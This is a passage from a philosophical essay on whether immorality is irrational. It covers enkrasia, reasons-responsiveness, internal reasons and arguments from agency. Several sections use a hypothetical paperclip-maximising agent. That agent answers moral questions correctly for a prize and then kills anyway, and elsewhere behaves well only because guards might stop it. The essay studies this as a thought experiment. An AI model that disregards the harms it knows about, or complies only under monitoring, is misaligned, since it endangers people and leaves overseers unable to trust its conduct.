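The weak-willed poisoner has both beliefs, so she violates enkrasia. The amoralist has only the moral belief. She thinks that morality gives her no reasons and concludes that she ought to take the firm. Even if that conclusion is false, she does not violate enkrasia when she intends to take the firm.

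In *The Motivation Question*, Southwood accepts for the sake of argument that someone can believe she morally ought to do something without believing that she ought to do it all things considered, which many philosophers influenced by Kant deny. He objects that Broome's account leaves out a common way of being moved by morality. He imagines seeing another surfer knocked unconscious in a heavy swell. He believes that he morally ought to save her and at once intends to, without forming any view about what he ought to do all things considered. Southwood sees nothing irrational in going straight from the moral belief to the intention.

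But even if rationality permits this step, it does not follow that rationality requires it, so the amoralist can decline to take it. Southwood also thinks the step seems irrational for someone who, like the amoralist, believes it is *not* the case that she ought to do the act. If she formed the intention to spare her partner only because murder is morally wrong, she would be acting on a consideration she has decided does not settle the matter, and by this standard she would be less rational for doing so.

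An agent with no concept of "ought" avoids this requirement even more easily. The original paperclip agent may know which acts are wrong, but it never asks what it ought to do, so it never forms the kind of belief the requirement applies to. A realist may say that the agent is missing an important truth, but epistemic rationality does not require an agent to investigate every question or acquire every concept needed to do so.

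### Lee's reduction to means and ends

The philosopher Wooram Lee argues that enkrasia is not an independent requirement. On this view, akrasia is a failure to take the means to one's end, because anyone who believes that she ought to do something, all things considered, already has the end of doing what she ought.

Suppose Ines has a free Saturday. She considers visiting her father, going to a colleague's party or staying at home, and concludes that she ought to visit her father. She could also fly to Lisbon or spend the day raising money for famine relief, and if she had considered those options, she might have reached a different conclusion. So to conclude that she ought, all things considered, to visit her father, she must have settled on a set of options.

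Lee argues that being settled on these options cannot be a belief. The obvious candidate beliefs do seem to fail. Ines does not believe these three are the only things she can do, because she knows there are flights to Lisbon. She need not believe they are better than everything else, because she has not made the comparison. She may predict that she will do one of the three, but she could predict this while still wondering whether she should do something else. Lee concludes that being settled on the options is an intention to do what she ought to do out of the three.

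If so, means-end rationality is enough to get Ines to an intention:

1. She intends to do what she ought to do out of the three options.
2. She believes that, of the three, she ought to visit her father.
3. She therefore has to visit him to achieve her end, and she can see this.
4. So, as long as she keeps the end and the belief, means-end rationality requires her to intend to visit him.

If Lee is right, the weak-willed poisoner is irrational by the standard of the commenter's i-rationality alone. In judging that she ought to spare her partner, she already intends to do what she ought. She defeats this end when she pours the poison, much as she would defeat her plan to get the firm if she emptied the vial into the sink. Everyone accepts an exception for agents who already value following moral facts, and a similar exception would then cover everyone who makes judgments of this kind. But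 the end Lee describes is to do what one ought, which may differ from doing what is *morally* right. The amoralist has this end too, and thinks she achieves it by killing her partner.

The reduction matters especially to those who think practical rationality consists entirely of instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view appears to threaten the "rational authority" of morality. If Lee is right, people who hold this view must still accept enkrasia.

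However, the reduction also makes it easier for the poisoner to escape. The earlier argument relied on epistemic rationality to stop her from giving up her belief. If she cannot have that belief without settling on a set of options and intending to choose as she ought, it is no longer clear that her evidence can require her to have it. Evidence that killing her partner would be terrible supports other beliefs, but perhaps she could give up the intention and still believe everything that her evidence requires.

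We can test this with the paperclip agent, which we earlier imagined learning moral facts because someone gives it a thousand clips for each correct answer. Suppose we teach it the concept of "ought" and offer the same prize for telling us whether it ought, all things considered, to perform the deadly act or the harmless one that yields fewer clips. Suppose also that it ought to choose the harmless act, and that it works this out. It gives the correct answer, collects the prize, and then performs the deadly act. Unlike the sailor, it knows that the answer applies to itself. But it forms its belief as a spectator, as a chess commentator might conclude that White ought to move the bishop without intending to move anything.

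Lee could say that the agent lacks an all-things-considered belief, because it never settled on the two acts as options to choose between. This is better than saying that it lacks the belief merely because it is unmoved, since Lee can point to something else the agent lacks. But then the agent is neither akratic nor instrumentally irrational, and it need not be mistaken about the facts.

If we say instead that the agent does have the belief, the reduction fails for this agent, because it compared a definite set of options that we supplied and reached a verdict without intending to act on it. The agent would then be akratic, but we could call it irrational only if enkrasia is a requirement in its own right. Either way, it does what i-rationality requires.

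Lee's argument is more convincing for people who ask what they ought to do because they are trying to decide than for people who ask out of curiosity or because somebody is paying for the answer. In *A puzzle about enkratic reasoning*, Way (2020) imagines wanting to stop for bagels when you are already late for an appointment. Once you conclude that you ought to stop, you can end your deliberation by forming the intention to stop. Someone who deliberates like this plausibly intended all along to do whatever she concluded she ought to do.

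### Doubts about whether akrasia is irrational

Reisner questions whether akrasia is a kind of inconsistency. It is inconsistent to believe that something is necessarily true and also that it is false, because whatever is necessary is true. But people often fail to do what they ought to do, so "I ought to tell him" does not contradict "I won't tell him". Reisner says the means-end rule is different because it reflects a logical relation between what a person intends and what she believes. A Humean could use this difference to accept the means-end rule but reject enkrasia, unless Lee is right that one is a case of the other.

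Reisner suggests that akrasia may be a milder fault, which he calls disunity. Someone who says "I believe I ought to fear this tiger, but I don't" has not contradicted herself, but by her own account she is not as she ought to be. Strictly, avoiding disunity requires you to intend an act if you believe you ought to *intend* it, which may differ from believing you ought to *do* it. Suppose an eccentric will pay you a fortune tonight for intending to drink a mild toxin tomorrow, whether or not you drink it. You might well believe you ought to intend to drink the toxin but deny that you ought to drink it. Reisner considers whether the usual form of enkrasia is a requirement of agency, in which case someone who breaks it would be defective as an agent but not irrational.

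The poisoner has no separate incentive to form an intention, so her reasons for intending to spare her partner are the same as her reasons for doing so. By her own judgment, she ought to have an intention that she lacks. She therefore shows disunity whichever form of the requirement we use. Whether this makes her irrational depends on whether rationality includes more than logical consistency.

Nomy Arpaly gives the best-known defence of an akratic person. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought not to hide Jim, an escaped slave, but hides him anyway. As Broome reports, Arpaly thinks Huck's decision is rational because it coheres well with his other attitudes. On the narrow reading of enkrasia, rationality requires Huck to intend not to hide Jim, which is hard to accept. On the wide reading, he can satisfy the requirement by giving up his belief, which seems to be what he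 should do.

The poisoner cannot use the same defence, because her evidence supports her belief. But if she is ambitious and has never much liked her partner, her decision might cohere with her other attitudes as well as Huck's does with his. If that were enough to make an akratic decision rational, hers might be rational too. Robert Audi and others have also argued that akrasia can be rational, though *Rational Akrasia* (Brunero 2013) maintains that their arguments fail.

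Coates thinks that akrasia is always irrational but that an akratic *intention* may not be. His example is Alex, a nursing student who has lost interest in nursing and has a talent for repairing motorcycles. Alex believes he ought to finish his course, because nursing is respectable and people should finish what they start. He decides to leave anyway and work in a friend's repair shop. He thinks he is making a mistake, but he is moved by his talents and interests, which in fact make this the better choice. In Coates's view, Alex's belief is irrational and his intention is not. The poisoner's belief is rational because it is well supported, and her intention is irrational.

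Coates also thinks that a person can intend what she believes she ought to do without being rational. In his example, Ryan believes that he should diet and exercise for his health, but he is too lazy to intend to. Then his boss hints that he should try her new regimen, and he takes it up to please her, although he thinks he should resist his urge to flatter her. He now meets the simple form of the requirement, but only by accident. Coates proposes that people should base the belief and the intention on the same considerations. He does not think that the intention must be based on the belief itself, because to say that you ought to do something is only to say that you have strong enough reasons to do it. Counting this as a further reason would count those reasons twice.

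This proposal matters for agents that behave well for the wrong reasons. The paperclip agent might believe that it ought to choose the harmless act because the other act would kill someone, but intend to choose that act only because guards might otherwise stop it. The agent would then satisfy Broome's version of the requirement but not Coates's.

Way raises a puzzle about the step from belief to intention. Suppose that, through a coincidence you could not have foreseen, turning on your light will badly burn your neighbour. Many people think you still ought to turn it on, because what you ought to do depends on what you are in a position to know. If they are right, your belief that you ought to turn it on is true. Yet given all the facts, turning on the light is the wrong choice, so the intention to do it seems incorrect. Good reasoning should not lead from a correct belief to an incorrect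 intention. Way answers that which intention is correct also depends on what you are in a position to know. The poisoner cannot appeal to this puzzle, because the poisoner knows exactly what the poison will do.

### When requirements conflict

Heinzelmann argues that enkrasia can conflict with another of Broome's requirements, which is about persisting in your intentions. Under this requirement, if you intend to do something and nothing cancels the intention, you must later either still intend to do it or be considering whether to do it. In Heinzelmann's example, a dieter whose boss has invited her to a banquet has to choose at lunchtime between two courses and three. She believes she ought to skip dessert, but gives in to temptation and orders it. Changing the order would be a nuisance and might offend her host, so she also believes she ought not to reconsider.

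By dinnertime, enkrasia requires the dieter to intend to skip dessert and not to reconsider, while the persistence requirement tells her to intend to have dessert or else reconsider. She cannot satisfy both while she keeps her beliefs, and her evidence may require her to keep them. Broome accepts that some people cannot be fully rational, and regards this as a problem for them, not for his theory. Heinzelmann replies that a theory of rationality should still be able to guide such people, whereas on Broome's account the dieter is irrational whether she politely declines dessert or smears it in her host's face.

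Such a conflict is harder to construct for the poisoner. Suppose she decided on Monday to kill her partner, and on Tuesday she still believes that she ought not to. The persistence requirement allows her to reconsider, and she can then intend to spare her partner. She would be in the dieter's position only if she also believed that she ought not to reconsider, and it is hard to see what evidence she could have for that.

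Heinzelmann's other example is more troubling for a moral realist. Agamemnon believes both that he ought to sacrifice his daughter to appease a goddess and that he ought not to. Enkrasia requires him to intend to sacrifice her and to intend not to, but rationality also forbids conflicting intentions. Broome agrees that nobody in this position can be rational, and accepts a further requirement not to have such a pair of beliefs. But if moral dilemmas are real, a person with flawless beliefs could face one, and epistemic rationality would forbid her to give up either belief. The argument that required the poisoner to form an intention would then require her to form two that cannot both succeed.

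Heinzelmann concludes that rationality consists in responding to the reasons available to us, not in coherence. On this view, Agamemnon may be responding rationally to a terrible situation when he believes he is in a dilemma. The amoralist intends to do what she believes she ought to do, but we can still ask how well she responds to the reasons available to her.

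## Rationality as responding to reasons

A man who believes that the earth is flat may have beliefs that fit together perfectly. He thinks the scientists who say it is round belong to a conspiracy, and he can explain away every photograph. Most people would still call him irrational, because he has overwhelming evidence that the earth is round and does not respond to it.

Worsnip uses a case like this to separate two kinds of rationality. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's attitudes, which includes having consistent beliefs, taking the means to one's ends and intending to do what one believes one ought to do. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one has. The man who thinks the earth is flat may be structurally rational but is substantively irrational.

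On Worsnip's view, the same is true of the amoralist. Her beliefs and intentions fit together, but she knows that the dose will kill her partner and gives this no weight. Worsnip's "boringly moderate" conclusion is that gross immorality involves substantive irrationality but not structural irrationality. It rests on two theses:

- Moral considerations necessarily bear on what it is rational to do.
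- Gross immorality necessarily involves irrationality.

An act is grossly immoral, in the technical sense used here, if the moral considerations against it outweigh everything in its favour.

Both theses make an exception for people who are ignorant through no fault of their own. Misleading evidence about morality might excuse someone, just as not having heard about the platform change excuses the traveller who waits in the wrong place. But people have no such excuse if they are ignorant because they ignored good evidence or because suffering doesn't strike them as important. If these people were excused, the theses would imply only that people are irrational when they fall short of their own moral standards.

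The poisoner knows that the murder is wrong, so she cannot plead ignorance of the moral fact. She might instead claim not to know that its wrongness is a reason not to commit it. Worsnip allows that blameless ignorance of this kind may also be an excuse, but the poisoner would need misleading evidence for it. A student whose teachers had given her only brilliant arguments that morality gives nobody reasons might have such evidence, but the poisoner's mere indifference to her partner's death would not make her ignorance blameless.

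An amoralist can therefore have flawless beliefs only if she has no decisive reason to spare her partner, or if her evidence does not reveal that reason. Otherwise she would believe that she ought to spare her partner, and would be the weak-willed poisoner rather than an amoralist.

### What moral requirements are supposed to provide

Philosophers use the name "moral rationalism" for several claims, three of which matter here:

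- If morality requires you to do something, you have some reason to do it.
- If morality requires you to do something, you have decisive reason to do it.
- If you violate a moral requirement, you are irrational.

Some philosophers also use the name for the view that we can know moral truths by reason alone, or that moral judgments come from reason rather than emotion. These views have little direct bearing on the poisoner, because she could discover by reason alone that murder is wrong and still ask why she should care.

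Suppose a violinist has promised to help her neighbour move house on the day of an audition that could make her career, and morality requires her to keep the promise. If moral requirements are always overriding, she ought to miss the audition, all things considered. Someone who accepts only the first claim on the list can say that the promise is a real reason but the audition is a stronger one. Worsnip uses the notion of gross immorality to avoid taking a side on whether morality is always overriding, but notes that when something outweighs a moral consideration, we often hesitate to call acting against that consideration immoral, and say only that it is morally less than ideal.

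The first claim is too weak to show that the paperclip agent is irrational. Earlier, *k* measured how much an agent minded doing wrong, and it was zero for this agent. Let *w* measure how strong a reason the wrongness of killing gives the agent not to kill, whether or not it minds. Suppose, generously, that each paperclip gives the agent one unit of reason to make it. Killing yields 40 extra clips, so the agent has most reason not to kill if *w* is greater than 40. If *w* is 1,000, the agent maximises its expected utility by killing but is substantively irrational. If *w* is 10, it has a reason not to kill but more reason to kill. Few moral realists would put *w* so low, but they have to defend how strong the moral reason is as well as the claim that it exists.

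This concept of rationality does better on the triviality test than a definition on which rational agents act on every moral fact they know. The examples of the shape of the earth and the man with a lump in his neck can convince us that people should respond to their reasons, and neither mentions morality. But to show that the poisoner is irrational, we need the separate premise that moral facts give everyone reasons, regardless of their desires.

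Worsnip's second thesis depends almost entirely on that premise. By definition, a grossly immoral act is one that a person has decisive reason not to do, and a substantively irrational person fails to respond to her reasons, so the thesis follows almost immediately. Someone who thinks that the wrongness of murder gives the poisoner no reason not to kill can accept the thesis but deny that the murder is grossly immoral in this sense.

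### Foot and the club rules

Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), argued that moral facts do not give everyone reasons. Kant had distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply to people because of something they want, from categorical ones, which apply whatever they want. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train home and then learn that he is not going home, we withdraw the advice, but we do not withdraw "you should not kill" when we learn that someone wants to kill.

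Foot accepts this difference but finds it outside morality too. The rule that you should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to people who think it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room does not take this back on hearing that the man is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation there. Yet few of us think that the rule by itself gives him a reason to obey. Anyone who thinks that moral rules do give people reasons must explain how they differ from the club's rules.

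Foot found no convincing explanation of morality's "binding force", and suspected that people who speak of it are describing feelings that strict moral teaching has left in them. A person can feel bound to do something in much the same way that he can feel he is falling without believing that he is moving downwards. She concluded that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it is guilty of "villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, because people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and he may be achieving his.

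Worsnip reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. If moral requirements gave everyone reasons, it would be irrational to violate them.
2. It is not necessarily irrational to violate them.
3. Therefore, moral requirements do not give everyone reasons.

The first premise is plausible only if "irrational" means failing to respond to reasons. Foot supports the second premise by pointing out that immoral people need not defeat their own purposes, but this shows only that they can be coherent. The conclusion does not follow, because "irrational" means different things in the two premises.

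Worsnip argues that anyone who accepts moral requirements should explain why the facts that create them do not also create reasons. Foot's comparison with the club survives this objection, because she could reply that the facts about the club create a requirement for the departing member without giving him a reason. A realist then has to find a difference between moral rules and club rules, and the best candidate is what the rules are about. The fact that the dose will kill someone still seems to be a reason not to pour it even if we forget the rule against murder, whereas there is hardly any reason to do what the smoking-room rule requires apart from the rule itself. A Humean will answer that the death seems to be a reason only to people who care about it.

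The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) notes that Foot later changed her mind. In an essay quoted in *Furthering Philippa Foot*, an online discussion, she explained that in 1972 she still held "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action". She had taken it for granted that reasons must be based on an agent's desires. This assumption would fill the gap in her argument, but it needs its own defence.

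### Reasons and existing motives

Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of the view that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her from the motives she already has to a motive for doing it. He called such reasons internal, and denied that there are external reasons, which people would have whatever their motives.

On this view, people can want to do things they have no reason to do. The woman with the glass of petrol wants to drink it only because she thinks it is gin, so she has no reason to drink it. Deliberation can also include vividly imagining what an act would be like. If the poisoner is fond of her partner and has avoided thinking about the death, she may have an internal reason to stop. The paperclip agent has no motive that could lead it, through deliberation, to care about anyone's life.

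In an example Bernard Williams took from a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and the family's honour depends on it. Owen hates everything about military life, and thinking more clearly would not change this. It is natural to take his side when he says he has no reason to enlist.

But Owen's family honour is rather like a club rule. If a man is cruel to his wife and has no motive that treating her better would serve, it is harder to agree with him that he has no reason to stop. Bernard Williams accepted that we can call such a man cruel or selfish, or say that things would be nicer if he changed. But he thought that people who insist the man has an external reason to change are trying to accuse him of irrationality, an accusation he called "bluff".

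The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replied in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that when we call the husband cruel or inconsiderate, we are already saying that he fails to be moved by reasons he has. But Scanlon would not call him irrational, because he reserved that word for people who fail to respond to what they themselves judge to be reasons. He and Worsnip can therefore agree about what is wrong with the husband and disagree only about whether to call it irrational. Worsnip thinks the charge of bluff, like Foot's argument, shifts between two senses of "irrational". It is implausible that every selfish person is incoherent, but this does not show that selfish people respond correctly to their reasons.

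Bernard Williams also argued that a reason for a person to act must be able to explain her acting. An external reason could do this only if she came to believe that she had it and this moved her. So there is an external reason only if anyone who deliberated rationally would acquire the motive, whatever motives they started with. If her deliberation begins from a motive she already has, the reason is internal. Otherwise, she has acquired a motive by reasoning from none, which Williams, following Hume, thought impossible.

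Worsnip asks what "deliberated rationally" means here. If it means only making one's attitudes coherent, defenders of external reasons never claimed that rational deliberation would give everyone the motive. If it includes responding to reasons, the poisoner could deliberate rationally by recognising that her partner's death counts against her plan and being moved by that. Anyone who insists that rationality could never require this of her without some earlier motive is denying that there are external reasons.

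The disagreement is clearer in the case of the paperclip agent, because no belief about reasons could motivate it. If reasons must be able to explain what this particular agent does, the wrongness of killing is not a reason for it. Derek Parfit denied that reasons and motives are so closely linked. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he borrowed Christine Korsgaard's example of someone so depressed that she cares about nothing. She can still believe that she has a reason to act, because she will later regret it if she doesn't. Unlike the paperclip agent, however, she may recover.

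Worsnip also argues that the amoralist can seem rational even if she has a reason to stop. Suppose Ben wants never to do anything wrong, and eating meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes. Ben knows about the suffering but has convinced himself, without good grounds, that it doesn't matter morally, so he eats meat. Even Bernard Williams would have to grant that Ben's desire gives him a reason not to. Yet in one sense Ben seems no more irrational than the amoralist. This cannot be because he lacks a reason. A better explanation is that his attitudes are coherent, and this explains our impression of the amoralist equally well.

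### What fully rational people would want

In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith agreed with Bernard Williams that reasons are connected with what people would want after ideal deliberation, but denied that reasons vary with the motives people start from. On this view, you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it in your actual circumstances. This version of you would have no false beliefs, know all the relevant facts, and have a set of desires as coherent as possible.

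The reference to your actual circumstances matters. A fully rational version of the losing squash player would be calm enough to walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he would want the actual, furious player to leave the court, because he knows that player would hit his opponent if he walked over. So leaving is what the player has reason to do.

Smith also claimed that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If they would all want the poisoner to put down the vial, she has a reason to do so even if doing so would satisfy none of her current desires.

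Many philosophers doubt that people's desires would converge if they became more coherent, because where we end up seems to depend on where we begin. A common example is an imaginary Caligula whose attitudes are perfectly coherent and who wants above all to make others suffer. He could learn every fact about his victims and use that knowledge to hurt them more. The paperclip maximiser has only one basic desire, so it has no others to reconcile it with.

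Smith could answer that neither of them is fully rational, but he would need to explain why without simply listing the desires that rational people have. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, made a similar point about theorists who say that nobody with terrible desires can be "thinking clearly". They can make this true by definition, but only if they have already decided which desires are irrational.

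In the 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Smith describes how doubts about such reasons could lead to an error theory. If we agreed with Kant that a moral prohibition, by its very concept, gives every rational agent a reason to comply, and with Hume that reason forbids no basic desire, we would have to conclude that there are no moral prohibitions. Ordinary moral claims would then presuppose something false, which is what an error theory holds.

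Our puzzle assumes that murder is wrong. If Kant is right about the concept of wrongness, this assumption implies that the amoralist has a reason not to kill. But a Humean who learns that "wrong" has this implication will no longer grant that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky's proposal to define moral facts as facts that compel every mind has the same drawback.

Smith himself rejects the error theory and tries to show that all ideal agents would share certain desires. He describes an ideal agent as one that can satisfy its desires, whatever they are, and know the world, whatever it is like. If grass is green, an agent that wants to believe grass is red cannot both satisfy this desire and know the colour of grass. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must have a stronger desire not to interfere with its ability to know things.

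He extends this to other people by arguing that an agent's abilities are more secure when those around it want to help and not interfere, so ideal agents would want to help everyone and interfere with no one. This step is doubtful because a paperclip maximiser would be safer among helpful neighbours, but that gives it a reason to want them to be helpful, not to become helpful itself.

### Agony on a Tuesday

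Parfit describes a man who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The case tests whether a coherent and well-informed person can have irrational desires. The man has no false beliefs that could explain his indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. He knows that he would be the one in pain and that the names of the days are mere convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

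A decision theorist can represent this man as maximising expected utility by assigning zero utility to any pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is still irrational, because the fact that the agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it, and preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational.

This criticism does not apply to every odd desire. Parfit uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", and he does not object to someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon because he likes the idea. He objects to concern that stops at an arbitrary line. He imagines another man who cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next year, and half as much about anything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks 11 months from now.

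Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies to Parfit. She holds that what people have reason to do depends on their own evaluative point of view, so a coherent person with strange values is a serious test of her view. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, Street thinks we can picture Parfit's man in two ways.

If his preferences change at midnight, as Parfit's description suggests, he arranges an agonising operation on Monday and tries to escape it on Tuesday. It is almost as if a different person took over his body each Tuesday, and we may be bothered partly because the person he is on other days makes the Tuesday person suffer.

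Alternatively, he may remain indifferent on Tuesdays, and Street calls this man Indy. When we imagine him in detail, he seems to meet the pain calmly, like a monk who can detach himself from the heat of burning coals. He hardly suffers in the ordinary way, so his choice of Tuesday seems less foolish.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy's pain feels different on Tuesdays, so he may be avoiding suffering and not care which day it is. We can test this by offering him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, a machine will cause the suffering and also make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that his usual detachment won't help. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

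This is a good reply to the claim that Indy is sensible. Street could still say that a man who chose the machine would baffle us without making any mistake by his own standards. But she would then be accepting the consequence that Parfit finds incredible rather than explaining it away.

Parfit's Tuesday example suggests that some basic desires can be irrational, but even if he is right, we still need an argument that the amoralist's indifference is irrational too. The man in the example already cares about his own pain and makes an exception for Tuesdays that nothing supports. Parfit finds the same fault in someone who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home and cares little about those a quarter of a mile further off. But he says only that having no concern for others at all is deplorable and "may not be irrational". He leaves open whether reason requires everyone to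 care about morality.

### If rationality is nothing but responding to reasons

Worsnip thinks there are two kinds of rationality, but some philosophers think there is only one. Safaei's *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons* (2024) describes their view that rationality consists entirely in responding correctly to reasons. On this view, incoherent people are irrational because at least one of their attitudes is not a correct response to reasons. One attraction of the view is that what is rational for people to do is always what they ought to do. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord both defend versions of it, and although one might therefore expect them to call the amoralist irrational, neither does, according to Worsnip.

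People are not irrational for ignoring reasons they could not have known about, so defenders of the view count only the reasons a person possesses. Lord holds that to possess a reason, a person must be in a position to know the relevant fact and must also know how to use it as a reason. This know-how requires being at least somewhat disposed to act on the fact. An amoralist with no such disposition does not possess the moral reasons against murder, and so is not irrational for ignoring them. Lord accepts this result and points out that we can condemn her in other ways.

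A person can do what her reasons support without responding to them, which gives some motivation for requiring know-how. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper charges fair prices because a good reputation brings in customers. The paperclip agent is like him when it chooses the harmless act only because guards might stop the harmful one. Safaei argues that responding to a reason requires competence in treating it as a reason, but doesn't require any beliefs about reasons.

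But even if we need this competence to respond to a reason, we may not need it to be at fault for failing to respond. The man who thinks the earth is flat is not disposed to believe scientists, so by Lord's standard he does not possess their testimony as a reason and is not irrational to reject it. Worsnip finds this unacceptable, and adds that people with no disposition to follow their reasons seem, if anything, less rational than people who have the disposition but fail to use it.

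Kiesewetter excuses the amoralist in a different way. He thinks a person who fails to respond to her reasons is irrational only if her attitudes guarantee that failure, so that no possible evidence could support them all. For example, nobody could have evidence that supports believing both that it is raining and that it is not. Kiesewetter thinks that indifference to future Tuesdays also meets this test. An intention to kill usually does not, because killing someone might be the only way to prevent something worse.

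Worsnip objects that this test has little to do with how badly someone has failed to respond to reasons. Starting a nuclear war could do more good than harm in some strange circumstances, so intending to start one is not irrational by Kiesewetter's test, even for someone who knows that it would be a catastrophe. But if the right act is necessarily the one with the best consequences for everyone, and moral reasons always outweigh other reasons, no circumstances could support choosing your cousin's slightly smaller happiness over a stranger's slightly greater happiness. A person who intended this would therefore be irrational by the test.

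The result of the test also depends on how we describe an intention. Some possible evidence could support killing a person, but perhaps none could support killing one merely to get 40 more paperclips. Under the second description, the paperclip agent may be irrational after all, although Kiesewetter did not want to count immoral intentions as irrational in general. Worsnip raises the same difficulty about torturing babies for fun.

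Safaei thinks that the view also doesn't explain why akratic people are irrational. Someone may be good at responding to reasons for action but bad at working out what those reasons are. The reasons she possesses could then permit her to believe that she ought to do something and also permit her not to intend it. Huckleberry Finn might be such a person if his upbringing gave him good grounds for thinking that he ought to turn Jim in, while he responded, through sympathy, to the better reasons for hiding Jim. If Huck is irrational, there is more to rationality than responding to reasons. Kiesewetter and Lord could avoid this conclusion by agreeing with Arpaly that Huck is not irrational.

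## Arguments that agency or consistency commits everyone to morality

An amoralist accused of ignoring her reasons can answer that she has no such reasons. Some philosophers therefore try to show that she is incoherent by her own standards. They start from something she cannot easily give up, such as acting for purposes or planning for her own future, and argue that it commits her to respecting other people. Such an argument might even apply to the paperclip agent, which acts and plans as much as anyone does.

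### Pearce on impartiality

David Pearce's argument from felt suffering was not his only one. His comments, as HedWeb collects them, also contain an argument about bias:

1. The cow's preference not to have her throat cut is stronger than Jane's preference for a hamburger.
2. Jane gives her own preference more weight only because she feels it directly.
3. How directly she feels a preference is a fact about her access to it, and does not make the preference more important.
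4. Her sense of being at the centre of the world is an illusion, which natural selection produced because it helped our ancestors' genes to spread.
5. An ideally rational agent corrects for this illusion, so she weighs every preference by its strength, whoever has it.

Pearce illustrates this with two slave-owners, Jill and Jane. Both want a comfortable life, and neither believes in moral facts. Both know that their slaves' wish to be free is stronger than their own wish for comfort. Jill frees her slaves, while Jane keeps hers, reasoning that they have no means of getting what they want. Pearce thinks that only Jill is ideally rational. He compares her slaves to Pensioner Jill, the old woman she will one day be. Jill cannot feel her slaves' wish to be free or Pensioner Jill's wish not to be destitute, but she would be foolish to ignore Pensioner Jill's wish when tempted to raid her savings.

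The commenter khafra replied that a preference affects what an agent does only if some mechanism connects it to that agent's planning. Natural selection gave humans such a mechanism, partly by favouring people who helped their relatives, so our goals include some concern for others. A paperclip maximiser has no such mechanism. khafra also doubted that people today are any more rational than the average nineteenth-century plantation owner.

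Pearce answered that how an ideal agent should act and what would turn us into ideal agents are separate questions. He is right that a missing mechanism explains why Jane keeps her slaves but doesn't show that she reasons well. But khafra's point can also be made about rationality, because Pearce still has to show that a rational agent should be guided by any preferences other than its own.

Step 5 is supposed to show this, but it works only if Jane falsely believes that her comfort matters more to the universe than her slaves' freedom. A more accurate picture of the world would correct that belief, but she need not hold it. A runner can try to win a race without believing that she deserves to win more than the others do. Jane can likewise agree that she is not the centre of the world, and that her slaves' preference is stronger than hers, and still act on her own.

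The comparison with Pensioner Jill is harder to dismiss, because we have to say why it is irrational to neglect one's future self. A Humean can say that Jill already cares about her old age, so raiding her savings would defeat an aim she has now. In that case the comparison does not apply to Jane, who doesn't care about her slaves. If we say instead that Jill's future poverty is a reason to save even if she does not care about it now, then some reasons do not depend on present desires. We would then have to explain why a person's own future interests can give her such reasons but other people's interests cannot.

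In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit raised this as a serious problem for egoists who hold that reason requires everyone to provide for their own old age but not for anyone else's. The problem doesn't affect the paperclip agent, because it gives no special weight to its own interests and would destroy itself if that produced more clips.

### Nagel on being one person among others

Thomas Nagel developed the same comparison in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Prudent people, he thought, see the present as one time among others that are equally real. He argued that a similar thought about other people leads to altruism:

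1. I am one person among others who are equally real.
2. So whatever I judge about myself in the first person, I must be able to judge about the same person impersonally, leaving out the fact that he is me.
3. When I judge that I have a reason to stop my pain, I accept a justification for acting to stop it.
4. So when I make the same judgment impersonally, I must accept a justification for acting then too.
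5. I can do this only if the pain is a reason for anyone to stop it.

On this view, someone who refuses to go as far as step 5 resembles a solipsist, who believes that only he exists. Someone who stops earlier may say that other people are real, but he does not think of them as real when he decides what to do.

The last step is the doubtful one. An egoist can judge that each person, herself included, has a reason to stop their own pain. She can make this judgment impersonally, and it gives her a justification for acting once she adds that she is one of these people. Nagel later gave up the claim that all reasons must be reasons for everyone.

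He also appealed to a more familiar question: "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Most of us would resent it as well as dislike it, because we would think that our suffering gave the other person a reason to stop. If the poisoner would think this about someone who tried to poison her, she has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or admit that she has a reason to stop too. Many real people who say they don't care about morality are probably inconsistent in this way. But she can become consistent by giving up her resentment. Like the paperclip agent, she could then regard an attempt on her life as she would an avalanche, merely as a danger to avoid.

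Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, explains why seeing oneself as one person among others affects belief and action so differently. If I ask whether strontium is a metal, my question is about strontium. Anyone with my evidence should reach the same answer, and if you and I disagree, one of us is wrong. But if I ask what to do, my question is about me, and I will act on the answer myself, partly because of my own desires. Two people bidding for the same house can each decide to outbid the other without any mistake in their deliberation, even though they cannot both succeed. Williams accepts that a rational person can stand back from her desires and examine them, but they are still her desires, and examining them does not give her everyone else's.

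### Gewirth: from needing something to having a right to it

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to reach morality from the bare fact that people act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. I act for a purpose, which I therefore regard as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to succeed in any purpose at all.
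3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must hold that I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
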